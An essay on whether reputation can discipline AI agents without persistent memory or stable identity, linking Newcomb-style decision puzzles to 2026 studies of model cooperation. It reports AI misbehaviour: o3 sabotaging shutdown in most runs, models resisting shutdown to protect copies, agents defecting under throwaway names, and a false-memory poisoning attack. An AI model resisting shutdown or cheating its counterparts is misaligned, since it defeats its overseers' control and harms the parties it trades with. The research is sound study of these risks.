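# Reputation for AI agents without persistent memory or stable identity

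## How reputation explains cooperation that looks like a Newcomb problem

Reputation is information about an actor's past conduct that others use to decide how to treat that actor now. It lets people hire a builder they have never met or send money to a seller in another country, because cheating would make the next customer warier. In *Reputation*, a survey of online rating systems, Dingledine, Freedman and colleagues explain that this requires observers to link an act to an identity, and to link that identity's acts to one another. AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks for somebody, make this requirement harder to meet. Many keep no memory between tasks, and many run as identical copies or under names that anyone can create or drop within a minute.

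Whether reputation can work for agents without persistent memory or stable identity matters to anyone who trades with them. It also bears on an old dispute in decision theory, the study of what makes a choice rational. Decision theorists have invented situations in which those who cooperate or keep a promise tend to do well, even though these acts have no good effects. Everyday life can look full of such situations. The usual reply is that keeping a promise in everyday life does have a good effect, because it protects a person's reputation.

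### Newcomb's problem, the hitchhiker and the twins

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best known of these situations, and *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick, 1969) introduced it to philosophers. A being with an excellent record of predicting people's choices sets out two boxes. A transparent one holds $1,000. An opaque one holds $1,000,000 if the being predicted that the chooser would take only the opaque box, and nothing if it predicted that the chooser would take both. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act with the best effects. The being makes its prediction before the choice, so taking both boxes cannot change what is inside them and brings $1,000 more in either case. CDT therefore recommends taking both. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should choose the act that would be evidence of the best outcome. If the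 predictor is right 99 percent of the time, someone who takes one box can expect $990,000 and someone who takes both can expect $11,000, so EDT recommends taking one.

People who take one box end up richer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, defenders of CDT answer that the set-up rewards irrationality. They can grant that it would be wise to train oneself beforehand to become someone who takes one box, and still hold that the act of taking one box is a mistake.

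The hitchhiker comes from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A traveller's car breaks down in a desert at midnight, and the only other driver around is a stranger. The traveller offers him a large reward for a lift home, payable on arrival. But the traveller cannot lie convincingly, and he never does anything he believes will be worse for him. Once he is home, paying will be worse for him, so he knows he would not pay. The driver can tell, and the traveller spends the night in the desert. Parfit argued that the traveller cannot solve this by resolving on the spot to keep his promise, because nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do.

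Parfit used his story to examine theories of self-interest, and later writers turned it into a test for decision theories. In the version in Arbital's *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, the traveller will die without the lift, the price is $1,000 and the driver is an expert at reading faces. Under CDT, the traveller should not pay once in town, since paying cannot cause a rescue that has already happened. Under EDT, the traveller should not pay either, since they can already see the town and paying would be no further evidence of rescue. Followers of either theory therefore die in the desert unless they can bind themselves beforehand. The traveller should pay under theories that evaluate the output of the agent's whole decision procedure, both in the desert and in town, instead of the single act.

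The third puzzle uses a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players who cannot communicate each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In this example, cooperating lowers the cooperator's payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Player defects | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Each cell lists the player's own payoff first. Defecting gives a player 1 more whatever the other does (2 instead of 1, or 0 instead of −1), but two defectors get 0 each, while two cooperators get 1 each. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the other player is a copy, or near copy, of oneself. CDT still recommends defecting, because neither twin's choice causes the other's. EDT recommends cooperating, because each twin's choice is excellent evidence of the other's, so the expected payoff is about 1 for cooperating and about 0 for defecting.

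Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the dilemma is two Newcomb problems, one for each prisoner, with the other prisoner's choice taking the place of the prediction. One way to predict what someone will do is to see what a replica of them does in the same predicament, and a fellow prisoner is a replica of sorts. The replica need not be a good one. With $1,000 and $1,000,000 at stake, CDT and EDT recommend different choices once the agent expects the two prisoners' choices to match more than 50.05 percent of the time. Badici (2023), in *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem*, discusses the objection that the two problems differ in what the players know.

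Lewis favoured defecting in a prisoner's dilemma, however alike the players are, and taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. He answered readers who dismiss Newcomb's problem as a fantasy by pointing out that prisoner's dilemmas are "deplorably common in real life".

### The ordinary explanation

Lewis's prisoners choose once, and neither can affect whether he gets his own million. Most people deciding whether to keep a promise are in a different position, because their choice affects how others treat them later. Suppose the driver in the desert case lives in the traveller's town. If the traveller doesn't pay, the driver will remember and tell the neighbours, and nobody will stop the next time the car breaks down. In this version, paying has good effects, so CDT recommends it. The driver can work this out too, and so will give the lift without having to read the traveller's face. Parfit's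 case depends on the stipulation that paying would be worse for the traveller, which is usually false for somebody with a reputation to protect in a small town.

In Newcomb's problem, the prediction comes before the act, so the act cannot affect it. When reputation is involved, an act affects predictions about later acts, so what the traveller does tonight shapes what a driver will believe next month. Cooperation that looks like a vain attempt to influence a past prediction is then a way to secure favourable predictions in the future.

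*Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners' Dilemmas* (*Philosophy of Science*, 2005) argues that a chooser should take one box if the problem will recur indefinitely and both boxes if it happens only once. On this view, Nozick's story could describe either case, so one-boxers and two-boxers are each right about one reading of it. The story gives this some support, since Nozick's being has correctly predicted the chooser's own earlier choices. The argument plausibly explains people's intuitions, but it does less to settle the dispute, because committed one-boxers still take one box after hearing that the game will never recur. It also requires a predictor that relies on past choices. If the predictor scanned the chooser's brain afresh each time, a follower of CDT would have little reason to take one box, however many rounds there were.

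There is also a serious case that reputation doesn't fully explain this cooperation. People reveal how they will act through their faces, voices and habits, mostly without control, and others act on what they notice. An unreliable person can lose one job after another because employers sense his disposition before he has done anything, even if he makes the choice with the best effects each time. If so, a great many human dealings have some Newcomb structure. People also often behave well in encounters that nobody will remember, perhaps because a sense of honour developed in small groups where people long remembered each other's conduct, and it persists elsewhere.

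Reputation can account for part of that, because it explains where the traveller's sense of honour came from. But it gives him no reason to act on it when he is certain that no one will ever find out. Real cases are probably mixtures of the two, and the way to separate them is to remove the memory and see whether any reason to pay remains.

### How much future the explanation needs

Suppose the same two players meet again and again, and after each round there is a chance δ that another round follows. Suppose also that each plays a trigger strategy, which means cooperating until the other defects and then defecting for good. A player who keeps cooperating gets 1 in this round, 1 in the next if there is a next, 1 in the round after that with chance δ², and so on. The expected total is

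1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ).

A player who defects gets 2 at once and 0 in every round after it. Cooperation therefore pays when

1/(1 − δ) ≥ 2, that is, when δ ≥ 1/2.

*Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity* (Nowak and Sigmund, 2005) sets up the same game with a general cost c and benefit b. Mutual cooperation then yields b − c per round and a lone defection yields b, so the condition for cooperation is (b − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ b, which simplifies to δ ≥ c/b, where δ is the chance of another round. Delaying the defection does not change this condition, because the player faces the same comparison in every round.

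Defecting is worth 2. Cooperating is worth 5 at δ = 0.8 but only about 1.43 at δ = 0.3, so a sensible player cooperates in the first case and defects in the second.

The same calculation applies to the hitchhiker. Treat the lift and the reward as the two acts of cooperation, each of which lowers the giver's payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. When the traveller reaches town, he has already received his 2, and paying the driver lowers his payoff by 1. In return, he gets the prospect of later lifts on the same terms, each worth a net 1 to him and together worth δ/(1 − δ). That total is at least 1 exactly when δ is at least 1/2. EDT and CDT now give the same advice, because an act with good effects is also evidence of a good outcome. Ordinary promise-keeping is therefore little evidence for either theory over the other.

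Above the threshold, cooperation is possible but not guaranteed. If both players expect defection, neither gains by cooperating alone, whatever δ is. If both know which round is the last, they defect in it because they have no future cooperation to protect, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier round. Under trigger strategies, a single accidental defection ends cooperation for good. The calculation also assumes a decision-maker who cares about later payoffs. A high δ doesn't help without a stake, which is the future value that a decision-maker cares about and would lose through a worse record.

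### From one partner to many

The arithmetic is the same whoever provides the later payoffs because, as Nowak and Sigmund put it, in strategic thinking "only the payoffs matter, not by whom they are provided". A driver who will never see the traveller again can neither reward nor punish him, but later drivers can if they learn what he did. If all of them learn it and refuse him a lift when he has cheated, the threshold is 1/2 as before. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark that tests language models in games of this sort, has one prompt for repeated play with the same partners and another for play with changing partners who can see what the model did earlier. Both prompts give an 80 percent chance of a further round.

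The difference is the information players need. With a single partner, each player's own memory is enough. In a crowd, a player who responds to one bad experience by defecting against everybody punishes mostly innocent people, and this affects the cheat only after many rounds. Nowak and Sigmund conclude that retaliation has to be directed at the cheat, which requires more detailed knowledge of who did what. Villagers can get this knowledge from gossip, and strangers can get it from public records such as seller ratings. In both cases, someone has to be able to recognize the cheat as the person who cheated before.

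### What an AI agent consists of

A language model is a large file of numbers, called weights, that training produces. An instance is one running copy of the model. It has only the weights and its context, which consists of its instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents or search results it has received. The instance usually ends when its task does, and the weights stay the same. An agent is stateless if it carries nothing from one interaction to the next except what outside software supplies.

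That outside software is an ordinary program that starts instances of the model, gives them standing instructions (the system prompt) and connects them to tools such as a browser or a payment account. In many products it also saves notes to a memory store (a database or folder of files) and pastes some of them into the next instance's context. The agent's configuration consists of the weights, system prompt, tools, memory store and controlling code. The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts.

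In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) study how language models play against similar models. They give a comparable list of what two agents must share to be exact copies: the base model, the quantization (how coarsely the operator rounds the weights to save memory), the surrounding software and the prompt. They think exact matches are rare in practice. Near matches are common, because many users choose the same few highly capable models.

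Suppose a bicycle maker uses an agent to buy parts. On Monday an instance promises a supplier early payment for a rush delivery. By Friday the parts have arrived, and a different instance with the same weights handles the invoice. It has the promise in its context only if the controlling software saved a note on Monday and retrieved it on Friday. A third instance is meanwhile negotiating with the supplier's rival. The supplier sees only an account name. If Friday's instance does not pay early, who broke the promise, and who should bear the consequences?

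### Forgetting, copying and going unrecognised

In the case of Parfit's traveller, the same person makes the promise, remembers it, owes the money and can be recognized by the driver later. In AI agents, these features do not necessarily occur together, and the problems this causes are easy to confuse with one another.

It is not obvious how much an agent's forgetting weakens its reputational reason to pay. Friday's instance may have no record of Monday's promise, and it may have no later round of its own. But reputation depends on the supplier's memory, and the bicycle maker will want parts again next month.

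Copying also makes it unclear which agents a record applies to. If a thousand instances share a configuration, the conduct of one is good evidence about the rest. But one of them may be a fork, which is a copy made from a running agent or its stored state that then acts separately. If the fork cheats, the other instances may lose business even though they did nothing wrong.

Other agents cannot be recognised from one meeting to the next. *Tempting the Agent* (2026), an economic analysis of markets in which AI agents trade, points out that an agent's visible identity is easier to abandon and recreate when no verified, lasting principal stands behind it. A cheat keeps what it took and only has to build up a new name, so it escapes the punishment in the repeated game. If it could start afresh without losing anything, and its partners trusted newcomers, it would collect 2 in every round against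 the honest player's 1, and cheating would be more profitable at every value of δ.

If reputation fails for such agents, they lose the causal reason to cooperate, but that alone does not turn cases that merely looked like Newcomb problems into real ones. The two choices must also be correlated, strongly enough for the expected benefit of cooperating to outweigh the loss. Lewis noted that when the other player is too unlike oneself, or when both are apt to choose at random, CDT and EDT both advise defecting, which leaves an ordinary one-off dilemma. Sufficient correlation is hard to establish between human strangers. Between AI agents, the same copying that muddles the record can supply it, since two agents on the same weights may be running the same decision procedure. A driver who could run a copy of the traveller before offering the lift could predict his choice without reading his face.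 An agent that meets its own copy once, under a throwaway name and with no record kept, is very nearly in the twin prisoner's dilemma as philosophers first described it.

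## What reputation requires, and whose memory matters

An AI agent's reputation consists of what other people know about it, and they can remember this even if the agent forgets. Forgetting may therefore harm its reputation less than it seems to, even though it looks like the most damaging difference between the agent and Parfit's traveller.

Suppose a shopkeeper sells to travellers who never come back. Each sale is one round of the prisoner's dilemma, with an 80 percent chance that another customer follows. Customers record how he treated them in a ledger at the town gate. Later travellers read it before they buy, and nobody trusts him again once he has cheated. Honesty then earns him 5 in total and cheating earns him 2, the same as in the repeated game with a single partner.

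This arrangement depends on four things. Somebody keeps a record of the shopkeeper's conduct. A link, such as the name over his door, connects him to that record. He has a stake, because he wants the income from later customers. And he is aware of all three when he decides how to treat the customer in front of him. The following paragraphs remove these conditions one at a time.

- Without the ledger, every traveller trusts him afresh. Cheating brings 2 in every round, or 10 in total, against 5 for honesty.
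- Without the name over the door, the ledger can only warn of "a shop near the gate", and there are forty of those. The warning hurts all forty a little and him hardly at all, so cheating is again worth close to 10.
- If he retires tonight and doesn't care who takes over the shop, he has no stake. The last sale brings 2 if he cheats and 1 if he doesn't.
- If he has never heard of the ledger, he expects 10 from cheating, cheats, and ends up with 2.

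In the last case the ledger still protects the travellers, who learn to avoid him, but it gives him no reason to be honest. Conversely, a shopkeeper who wrongly believes a ledger exists will be honest for as long as he believes it.

### The shopkeeper with amnesia

Suppose that the shopkeeper loses his memory every night. Each morning he reads on a card beside his bed that he owns the shop, that customers write in a public ledger and that travellers consult it. He cannot recall his sales, but the ledger still lists them, his name is still over the door, and he wants tomorrow's income. Honesty is therefore worth 5 to him and cheating 2, as before.

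Amnesia does cause the seller problems. He will break promises he has no note of. He won't recognise a customer who cheated him last week unless someone keeps a ledger on customers too, and he can't contest a false entry about a sale he has forgotten. These problems are good reasons to give him a notebook, but they don't give him a motive to cheat.

Suppose a stateless instance takes his place, and the bicycle maker's system prompt tells it that the marketplace logs every deal under the company's account and that suppliers check the log. The marketplace keeps the record, the account links the deals to one another, and the prompt makes the instance aware that suppliers will see them. Monday's promise can also go in the log, or the supplier can quote it on the invoice.

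Unlike the shopkeeper, the instance won't be there tomorrow to spend the money. But if it gives weight to what the bicycle maker stands to lose, the totals are still 5 for paying and 2 for not paying. An employee in her last week at a firm can protect its reputation for the same reason.

Formal models of reputation generally leave out the actor's own memory, usually without comment. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, a 2025 simulation study, a donor's strategy consists of the probability of helping someone with a good reputation and the probability of helping someone with a bad one. The donor needs to know the other party's reputation but doesn't need to remember its own past actions.

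### Knowing a stranger's record

The travellers practise indirect reciprocity, which means they treat the shopkeeper according to how he treated other people. This disciplines him only if enough of them have read the ledger. Nowak and Sigmund's condition is that q, the chance that a partner knows a player's record, must exceed the cost of cooperating divided by its benefit. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 2, q must exceed 1/2.

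Someone who cheats everybody gets 2 from each partner who doesn't know his record and 0 from each partner who does, which averages 2(1 − q) per round. An honest player gets 1, so honesty does better when 1 > 2(1 − q), or q > 1/2. With a general cost c and benefit b, honesty does better when b − c > b(1 − q), or q > c/b. The calculation assumes that people cooperate with partners whose records they don't know. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) makes the same assumption about its simulated learners, who see a partner's reputation with probability q and otherwise treat the partner as good.

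This comparison ignores the cheat's first round, when there is no bad record to know about, and it takes a long future for granted. Putting both back in, a cheat gets 2 at once and then 2(1 − q) in each later round, so honesty pays when

1/(1 − δ) ≥ 2 + 2(1 − q)δ/(1 − δ), that is, when δq ≥ 1/2.

At δ = 0.8, partners must know the record at least 62.5 percent of the time. A record won't restrain an agent if few people read it, even when the agent has a long future ahead, and it won't restrain an agent on its last deal even if everyone reads it.

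*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for a game in which no two agents meet twice. In each round, one agent can give up c so that another gains b, and each then switches roles and meets a new partner. If only the recipient sees what the donor did, a self-interested donor never helps, because no future partner will know what the donor did and so helping cannot increase what the donor later receives. The result holds even if every agent remembers everything it has done.

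If everyone sees each act, cooperation can last whenever γ, the weight an agent puts on the next round relative to this one, is at least c/b, where c is the cost of helping and b is the benefit to the recipient. A donor who helps loses c, receives b a round later, loses c again, and so on, for a discounted total of (γb − c)/(1 − γ²). With a cost of 1, a benefit of 2 and γ = 0.8, the total is about 1.67, compared with 0 for a donor who refuses to help and whom others then refuse to help. Truthful public gossip by recipients works as well as direct observation. Universal defection remains an equilibrium in every version, as it does with a single partner.

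### Why a bare list of defections is not enough

Suppose Vera has defected and Omar, who meets her next, expects her to defect again. The ledger only counts defections, and later traders shun anybody who has one. At δ = 0.8, keeping a clean record is worth δ/(1 − δ) = 4 to Omar. If he defects to punish Vera, he gets 0 now and 0 afterwards. If he cooperates, he gets −1 now and 4 afterwards, or 3 in total. So he cooperates with a known defector, everybody else does the same, and Vera collects 2 in every round.

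The record therefore has to show whether Omar's defection was justified. Under a rule called standing, which *CoopEval* traces to the economist Robert Sugden, everyone starts good and becomes bad only by defecting against a partner who was good at the time. Punishing Vera then leaves Omar's record clean and earns him 0 + 4 = 4, which is more than 3.

But a reader now needs to know Vera's standing when Omar met her, which depends on the standing of the people she had cheated, and so on back. The cooperation proof in *CoopEval* that uses this rule requires the full history of partners' partners. With only a partner's own history, a weaker result holds, in which the threat of punishment deters cheating even though punishing might not be in the punisher's interest.

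One way out of this regress is to have someone judge each act when it happens and publish only the verdict. For example, the rule in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* sets an agent's new reputation based on its current reputation, its partner's reputation and what it did. This approach depends on reliable judges. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) recommends limiting unfounded accusations and dishonest gossip, which can give cooperative people a bad reputation. It also describes current language models as too forgiving to be reliable judges, since they let exploiters carry on.

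### A memory that belongs to everyone

A working version of the town ledger already exists for AI agents. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) presents Cairn, a service that an agent can consult before it uses a tool, a data source or another agent. The agent can send Cairn a rating afterwards, which stays in Cairn's log when the instance that wrote it ends.

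Cairn keeps two running totals for whatever it rates, one for favourable evidence and one for unfavourable, both starting at 1. It divides the favourable total by the sum of both, then moves the result towards 0.5 when there is little evidence. A newcomer scores 0.5 with zero confidence, which means there is no information about it yet. One completely negative rating lowers that score only to 0.458, which limits the damage a single dishonest rater can do.

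The evidence also has a half-life of three days. This keeps scores current when a service improves or declines, but it also limits how long cheating hurts an agent's score. By Cairn's formula, an agent that receives ten completely negative ratings at once drops to about 0.18. If nobody rates it for twelve days, its score recovers to about 0.48, almost the same as a stranger's. Here the community's forgetting, rather than the agent's, weakens reputation.

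Simulations by Chard and colleagues showed other ways the record can fail. When agents sent work only to peers with good scores, the system almost stopped detecting liars, because nobody dealt with them and no new evidence came in. False accusations did little harm until honest raters lost their majority, and then they overwhelmed the scores. In the live service, a search by task returned the right entry in its top five results 34 percent of the time when that entry had mostly bad reviews, and 72 percent of the time otherwise. An agent can still get a partner's score by looking it up by name, but if it relies on the search, q can be lowest for the partners it most needs to avoid.

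A popular measure of reputation may also be a poor guide to conduct. Chard and colleagues had a language model grade comments by 5,000 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The grades had almost no correlation (0.02) with karma, the platform's own score, so karma would barely help an agent decide whom to trust.

### Can anyone deter an agent that does not learn?

*Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) argues that all this misses the point, because reputation works by punishment, punishment needs a subject that lasts and suffers, and language-model agents are not such subjects. The paper lists eight preconditions for reputation, which human bodies more or less guarantee. Most of them fit under record, link, stake or awareness.

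| Precondition | What it demands | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent identity | The rated party lasts, so old ratings still apply to it | Link |
| Behavioural continuity | Past conduct predicts future conduct | Link |
| Iteration | The same parties keep interacting | Stake |
| Memory | Both the community and the rated party remember | Record, for the community's part only |
| Observability | Third parties see conduct or get reliable reports of it | Record |
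| Sanction sensitivity | The rated party experiences a worse reputation as a cost | Stake |
| Costly identity | A new name is expensive | Link |
| Social learning | Others see what happens to offenders and adjust | Awareness |

The real disagreement is over memory and sanction sensitivity. Hu and colleagues claim that the rated party must remember, and they cite Robert Trivers's work on reciprocal altruism, in which individuals recognise each other and return favours. But in reciprocal altruism each party has to remember what the other did, and a public record can supply that information, arguably better than an agent's own memory can. Hu and colleagues point out that operators can edit an agent's memory store without its knowledge, and they cite an attack that planted false memories in agents with 98.2 percent success. An operator at least can't edit a record that someone else keeps.

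Hu and colleagues make a more serious argument about sanctions. They imagine a "virtual jail", where someone writes into an agent's context that it has been punished for misconduct. The agent may write that it is sorry and promise to reform, but the lesson is lost when the context resets because the weights never changed. They conclude that such an agent can discuss consequences but not learn from them, and that deterrence fails because any fear it has lasts only as long as its context.

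This conflates correcting an offender, who learns from being punished, with deterring someone who foresees punishment. A driver who has never been fined slows down for a speed camera. She has to know what the camera does and mind losing the money, but she doesn't need to remember a past fine. The virtual jail is a good argument that punishing an instance will not correct it, but a warning in the next instance's prompt can still deter that instance. The expectation of punishment does have to persist between instances, but a prompt template can hold it, and so can frozen weights, which already encode a great deal about what happens to sellers with bad ratings.

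Firms have reputations even though they cannot suffer, so reputation may not require that the punished party suffer. Hu and colleagues reply that the people behind a firm do: shareholders lose wealth, executives face prosecution and employees lose jobs. That is true, but their reply implies that the party with the reputation can be different from the people who have a stake in it. An AI agent's principal can bear the loss as shareholders do, and so can the company that developed the model, which loses customers if its models cheat. Either can also correct the agent's behavior after orders fall off, by changing the prompt or replacing the model, much as a firm retrains its staff.

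Hu and colleagues accept that today's commercial services have operators who can bear the consequences, but they expect this to become less common. As agents delegate to other agents, the human at the end of the chain may be blamed for conduct she could neither see nor control. Some agents may have no principal, such as those that other agents created or that someone abandoned while they were still running. The worry about long chains seems right, since losing money only deters a principal who can do something about the conduct. The case of agents without principals is less clear. An agent that has to earn the money for its own computing would lose needed income if customers left, but whether that restrains it depends on whether it plans for its own continued operation.

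The objection fully applies to an instance that cares only about its current task, because no record, however public, will change what it does. Suppose the Friday instance aims only to close the invoice as cheaply as possible. It can read the log, understand that suppliers will see it, and still not pay early, because it gives no weight to next month's parts. It compares 2 with 1, while the bicycle maker compares 2 with 5.

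Some models do reason like this. Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, studied how Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model (one that works through a problem in text before it answers), played a 30-round prisoner's dilemma. It often worked out the expected payoff of the current round alone, found that defecting was better whatever the opponent did, and defected. Then they added a one-sentence reminder that the best move in a single round may not give the highest total. Before the reminder, the model cooperated with generous opponents 53 percentage points more often than with exploitative ones, and the reminder widened that gap to 80 points. So a principal can sometimes fix a narrow horizon by changing the prompt, but if the principal has no interest in the future either, nobody has a reason to fix it.

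### Telling a model that others will know

The same researchers came close to testing the shopkeeper with amnesia. In a separate set of single-round games, where the model had no past to remember, they told it in half the prompts that its choice would go on a public record for future opponents to see. In the other half, they told it that the choice was anonymous and unrecorded. The public version raised cooperation by 11.6 percentage points in three small reasoning models and by 3.9 points in two small non-reasoning models.

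These effects are modest, roughly as one would expect. The prompt supplied a record, a link and awareness, but the game ended after one round, so the model had little to gain from a better score. Jung and colleagues also varied the opponent's public score, which had a much larger effect than the model's own record. The reasoning models cooperated 53 points more often with high-scoring opponents than with low-scoring ones, and the other models 37 points more often.

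In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, the prompts gave each agent a stake in future rounds by describing it as self-interested and far-sighted and setting the weight on the next round at 0.99. In one condition, the prompt stated that nobody else would learn what the donor did. In the other, it stated that the recipient would post a message about it in a permanent public log. The four reasoning models never helped without the log and helped between 69 and 100 percent of the time with it. When the prompt specified a final round, they mostly refused even with the log, as the theory predicts. Ordinary chat models followed the incentives less closely, and GPT-4o Mini helped 36 percent of the time without the log.

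The agents in these games could also recall their own earlier rounds, so this is not a clean test of statelessness. But when Zhu and colleagues removed the agents' stored reflections on past play, they found that the reflections helped some weaker models but were not the main source of cooperation. The wording of the log mattered more. Cooperation fell sharply when recipients could post only a 1 or a 0 with no agreed meaning, and several models did worse than with full messages even after learning what the digits meant.

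### How reputation compares with other remedies

*CoopEval*'s results are less encouraging. It put six models into mixed groups: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The models, all instructed to maximise their own points, played four games: a prisoner's dilemma with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 2, a three-player public goods game, a trust game about investing and sharing the returns, and the traveller's dilemma, in which two sellers are tempted to undercut each other.

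In the reputation conditions, each model met a new partner every round and saw what that partner had done in the last three rounds. A fuller version also showed what the partner's earlier partners had done, and what those partners' own partners had done. Under repetition, the models kept the same partner. Under mediation, they could let a third party move for them according to a public plan, for example to cooperate if everyone delegates and defect otherwise. Under contracts, they could agree on payments that depended on how each player acted. The models themselves proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on them.

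The table gives average payoffs, rescaled so that 0 is what players get if all defect and 1 what they get if all cooperate.

| Condition | Prisoner's dilemma | All four games |
|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Reputation, partner's history only | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Reputation, with partners' partners | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.80 |

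Reputation helped, but much less than the alternatives. It did best in the trust game, scoring 0.67 with the partner's history only, and did not help in the traveller's dilemma, where it scored 0.04. Mediation and contracts need somebody to carry out the mediator's plan or enforce the payments, which an open market may not provide. Repetition doesn't need this, and it still beat reputation by a wide margin, even though the models saw three rounds of history in both cases.

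A self-interested model should cooperate if it expects the others to, so weak incentives don't explain the gap. Every partner could see the record, so q was 1, and the chance of another round was 0.8. Even if a defection counts against a player only for the three rounds it stays visible, the player gains 1 now and loses an expected 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51, or about 1.95, over those rounds.

In the reputation conditions, 58 percent of the models' explanations mentioned uncertainty about other players' intentions. In the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, most models defected at least half the time in the first round, before anyone had a record. Partners then punished defectors by defecting against them 80 to 100 percent of the time, and a history that lists only actions makes the punishers look like cheats too. Fuller histories should have shown that they were responding to earlier defection,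 yet cooperation was lower with those histories. Models may handle long nested records badly, which would fit with the success of plain-language gossip in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, where the witness had already judged the behaviour.

Two further results are hard to explain if the models reason well about reputation. Cooperation under reputation tended to rise when *CoopEval* made further rounds less likely, which is the opposite of what theory predicts and of what Zhu and colleagues found. The models in these groups also cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history.

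## Copies, forks and replaced parts: what a record is about

In the experiments described so far, each record belonged to one player, and the same model made that player's choices in every round. A supplier on an open marketplace can't count on this. Suppose the log lists 400 invoices that the bicycle maker's account paid on time. The instances that paid them have all ended, the bicycle maker may have switched to a cheaper model last week, and ten new instances may be using the account now. How well do the 400 payments predict whether invoice 401 will be paid on time?

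She wants the log to help her predict what the account will do and to give whoever decides about payment something to lose, but a record can do one without the other.

### Six things a record could describe

| Candidate | Does its past conduct predict its future conduct? | Does a sanction reach whoever decides? |
|---|---|---|
| Instance | Well, within one conversation, but it usually ends before anyone can use the record | Only if the instance gives weight to something that outlasts it |
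| Weights | On average over many instances, and better for some models than for others | It reaches the developer, through lost customers, but not the principal who wrote the prompt |
| Persona (the character a model plays) | As long as the model stays in character | No, because a persona owns nothing and its author can write another |
| Whole configuration | Best of all, until someone changes a part | It reaches the operator, who can replace the part at fault |
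| Name | Only while the same configuration and principal stay behind it | Yes, if the holder needs the name and can't cheaply replace it |
| Principal | Well for policies such as paying bills, poorly for technical mistakes | Yes, unless the principal can't see or control what the agent does |

An agent's configuration is the best guide to its behaviour, and its principal is usually the best target for a sanction. A name can connect a record to both, but the record then mixes two kinds of failure. The log lists a late payment the same way whether the bicycle maker instructed its agents to pay late or the model misread a due date. In the first case, the record should count against the bicycle maker, whatever model it uses next. In the second, the fault lies in the configuration and may disappear with the next update.

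### How much the weights reveal

Weights look like a promising subject for a record because many agents share them. Hu and colleagues cite a 2025 index of AI agents in which most products relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families. If conduct depended mainly on the weights, a supplier could learn about a stranger's agent from thousands of others on the same model.

How well one instance's record predicts another's behaviour varies a great deal. *M-CARE* (2026), a collection of case reports on AI misbehaviour in the format doctors use for patients, includes a Mistral model whose survival rate was 95 percent under one assigned persona and 15 percent under another. That model's record is of little use to someone who doesn't know its current persona. A Llama model in the same collection behaved in categorically different ways in English and in Korean. Anthropic's Haiku, by contrast, stayed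 much the same across circumstances, and resisted helpful guidance as well as harmful influence. One Haiku instance should therefore be a fairly good guide to the next.

Personas can also shift without anyone switching them. Anthropic's *Assistant axis* describes research on several open-weights models that links their usual helpful character to a pattern of neural activity and examines whether they misbehave when they leave that character. According to Hu and colleagues, the same research found that therapy-style and philosophical conversations sped up this drift about sevenfold.

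Developers train against this instability, and as they succeed, records about a model's weights should become better predictors of how its instances behave. Hu and colleagues object that a self engineers have to maintain is only a managed configuration. They also cite a proof that if a base model has any chance of producing a behaviour, some prompt will trigger it.

Whether the model has a self matters little to a supplier. Engineers also maintain the quality of a make of car, and its good safety record is still informative. The proof matters more to the supplier, because the bicycle maker writes the prompt. A record about weights can show how often a model cheats when nobody asks it to, but it is a much worse guide to what the model will do for a principal who wants to cheat and will search for the right wording. Stable training therefore helps most against mistakes and unrequested misconduct,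 and a supplier who doubts the bicycle maker's intentions still needs a record of the bicycle maker.

### What a model is told it is

A sanction restrains an instance only if the instance treats the loss as its own. That may depend on what it identifies with, which a prompt can change. Hu and colleagues summarise experiments in which Douglas, Kulveit and colleagues (2026) shifted an agent's identity from the instance to the weights, the persona or the whole system around the model. According to that summary, the shift altered behaviour as much as changing the agent's goals did, and interviewers' expectations influenced how models described themselves.

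If the same is true of cheating, a supplier should care about the identity in the prompt about as much as about the instructions. An instance that identifies with its weights might take into account a penalty that falls on later instances, while one that identifies with its own conversation might not. But a large change in behaviour doesn't necessarily make an instance more honest, and one prompt can remove an identity that another supplied.

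*How to Count AIs*, a March 2026 law article by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, discusses related evidence from Palisade Research's tests of whether models resist being shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when the prompt told it to allow "the machine" to be shut down instead of "yourself". Models that already resisted did so more when they read that the computer held the only copy of them. Arbel and colleagues infer that at least some models extend self-interested concern to their copies, though the models may also have been reacting to the dramatic wording.

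*Incoherent AI identities can also be stable*, a follow-up to the experiments by Douglas and colleagues, had models rate descriptions of possible identities. The models mostly preferred coherent descriptions to contradictory ones, but they rated a contradictory version of the "character" identity higher than a coherent "collective" one. This is weak evidence about how models behave, since a model can rate an identity highly without acting on it.

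### When a name and its behaviour come apart

Hu and colleagues describe three ways a record can become disconnected from the conduct behind it. They call all three laundering, although some cases involve no deceit.

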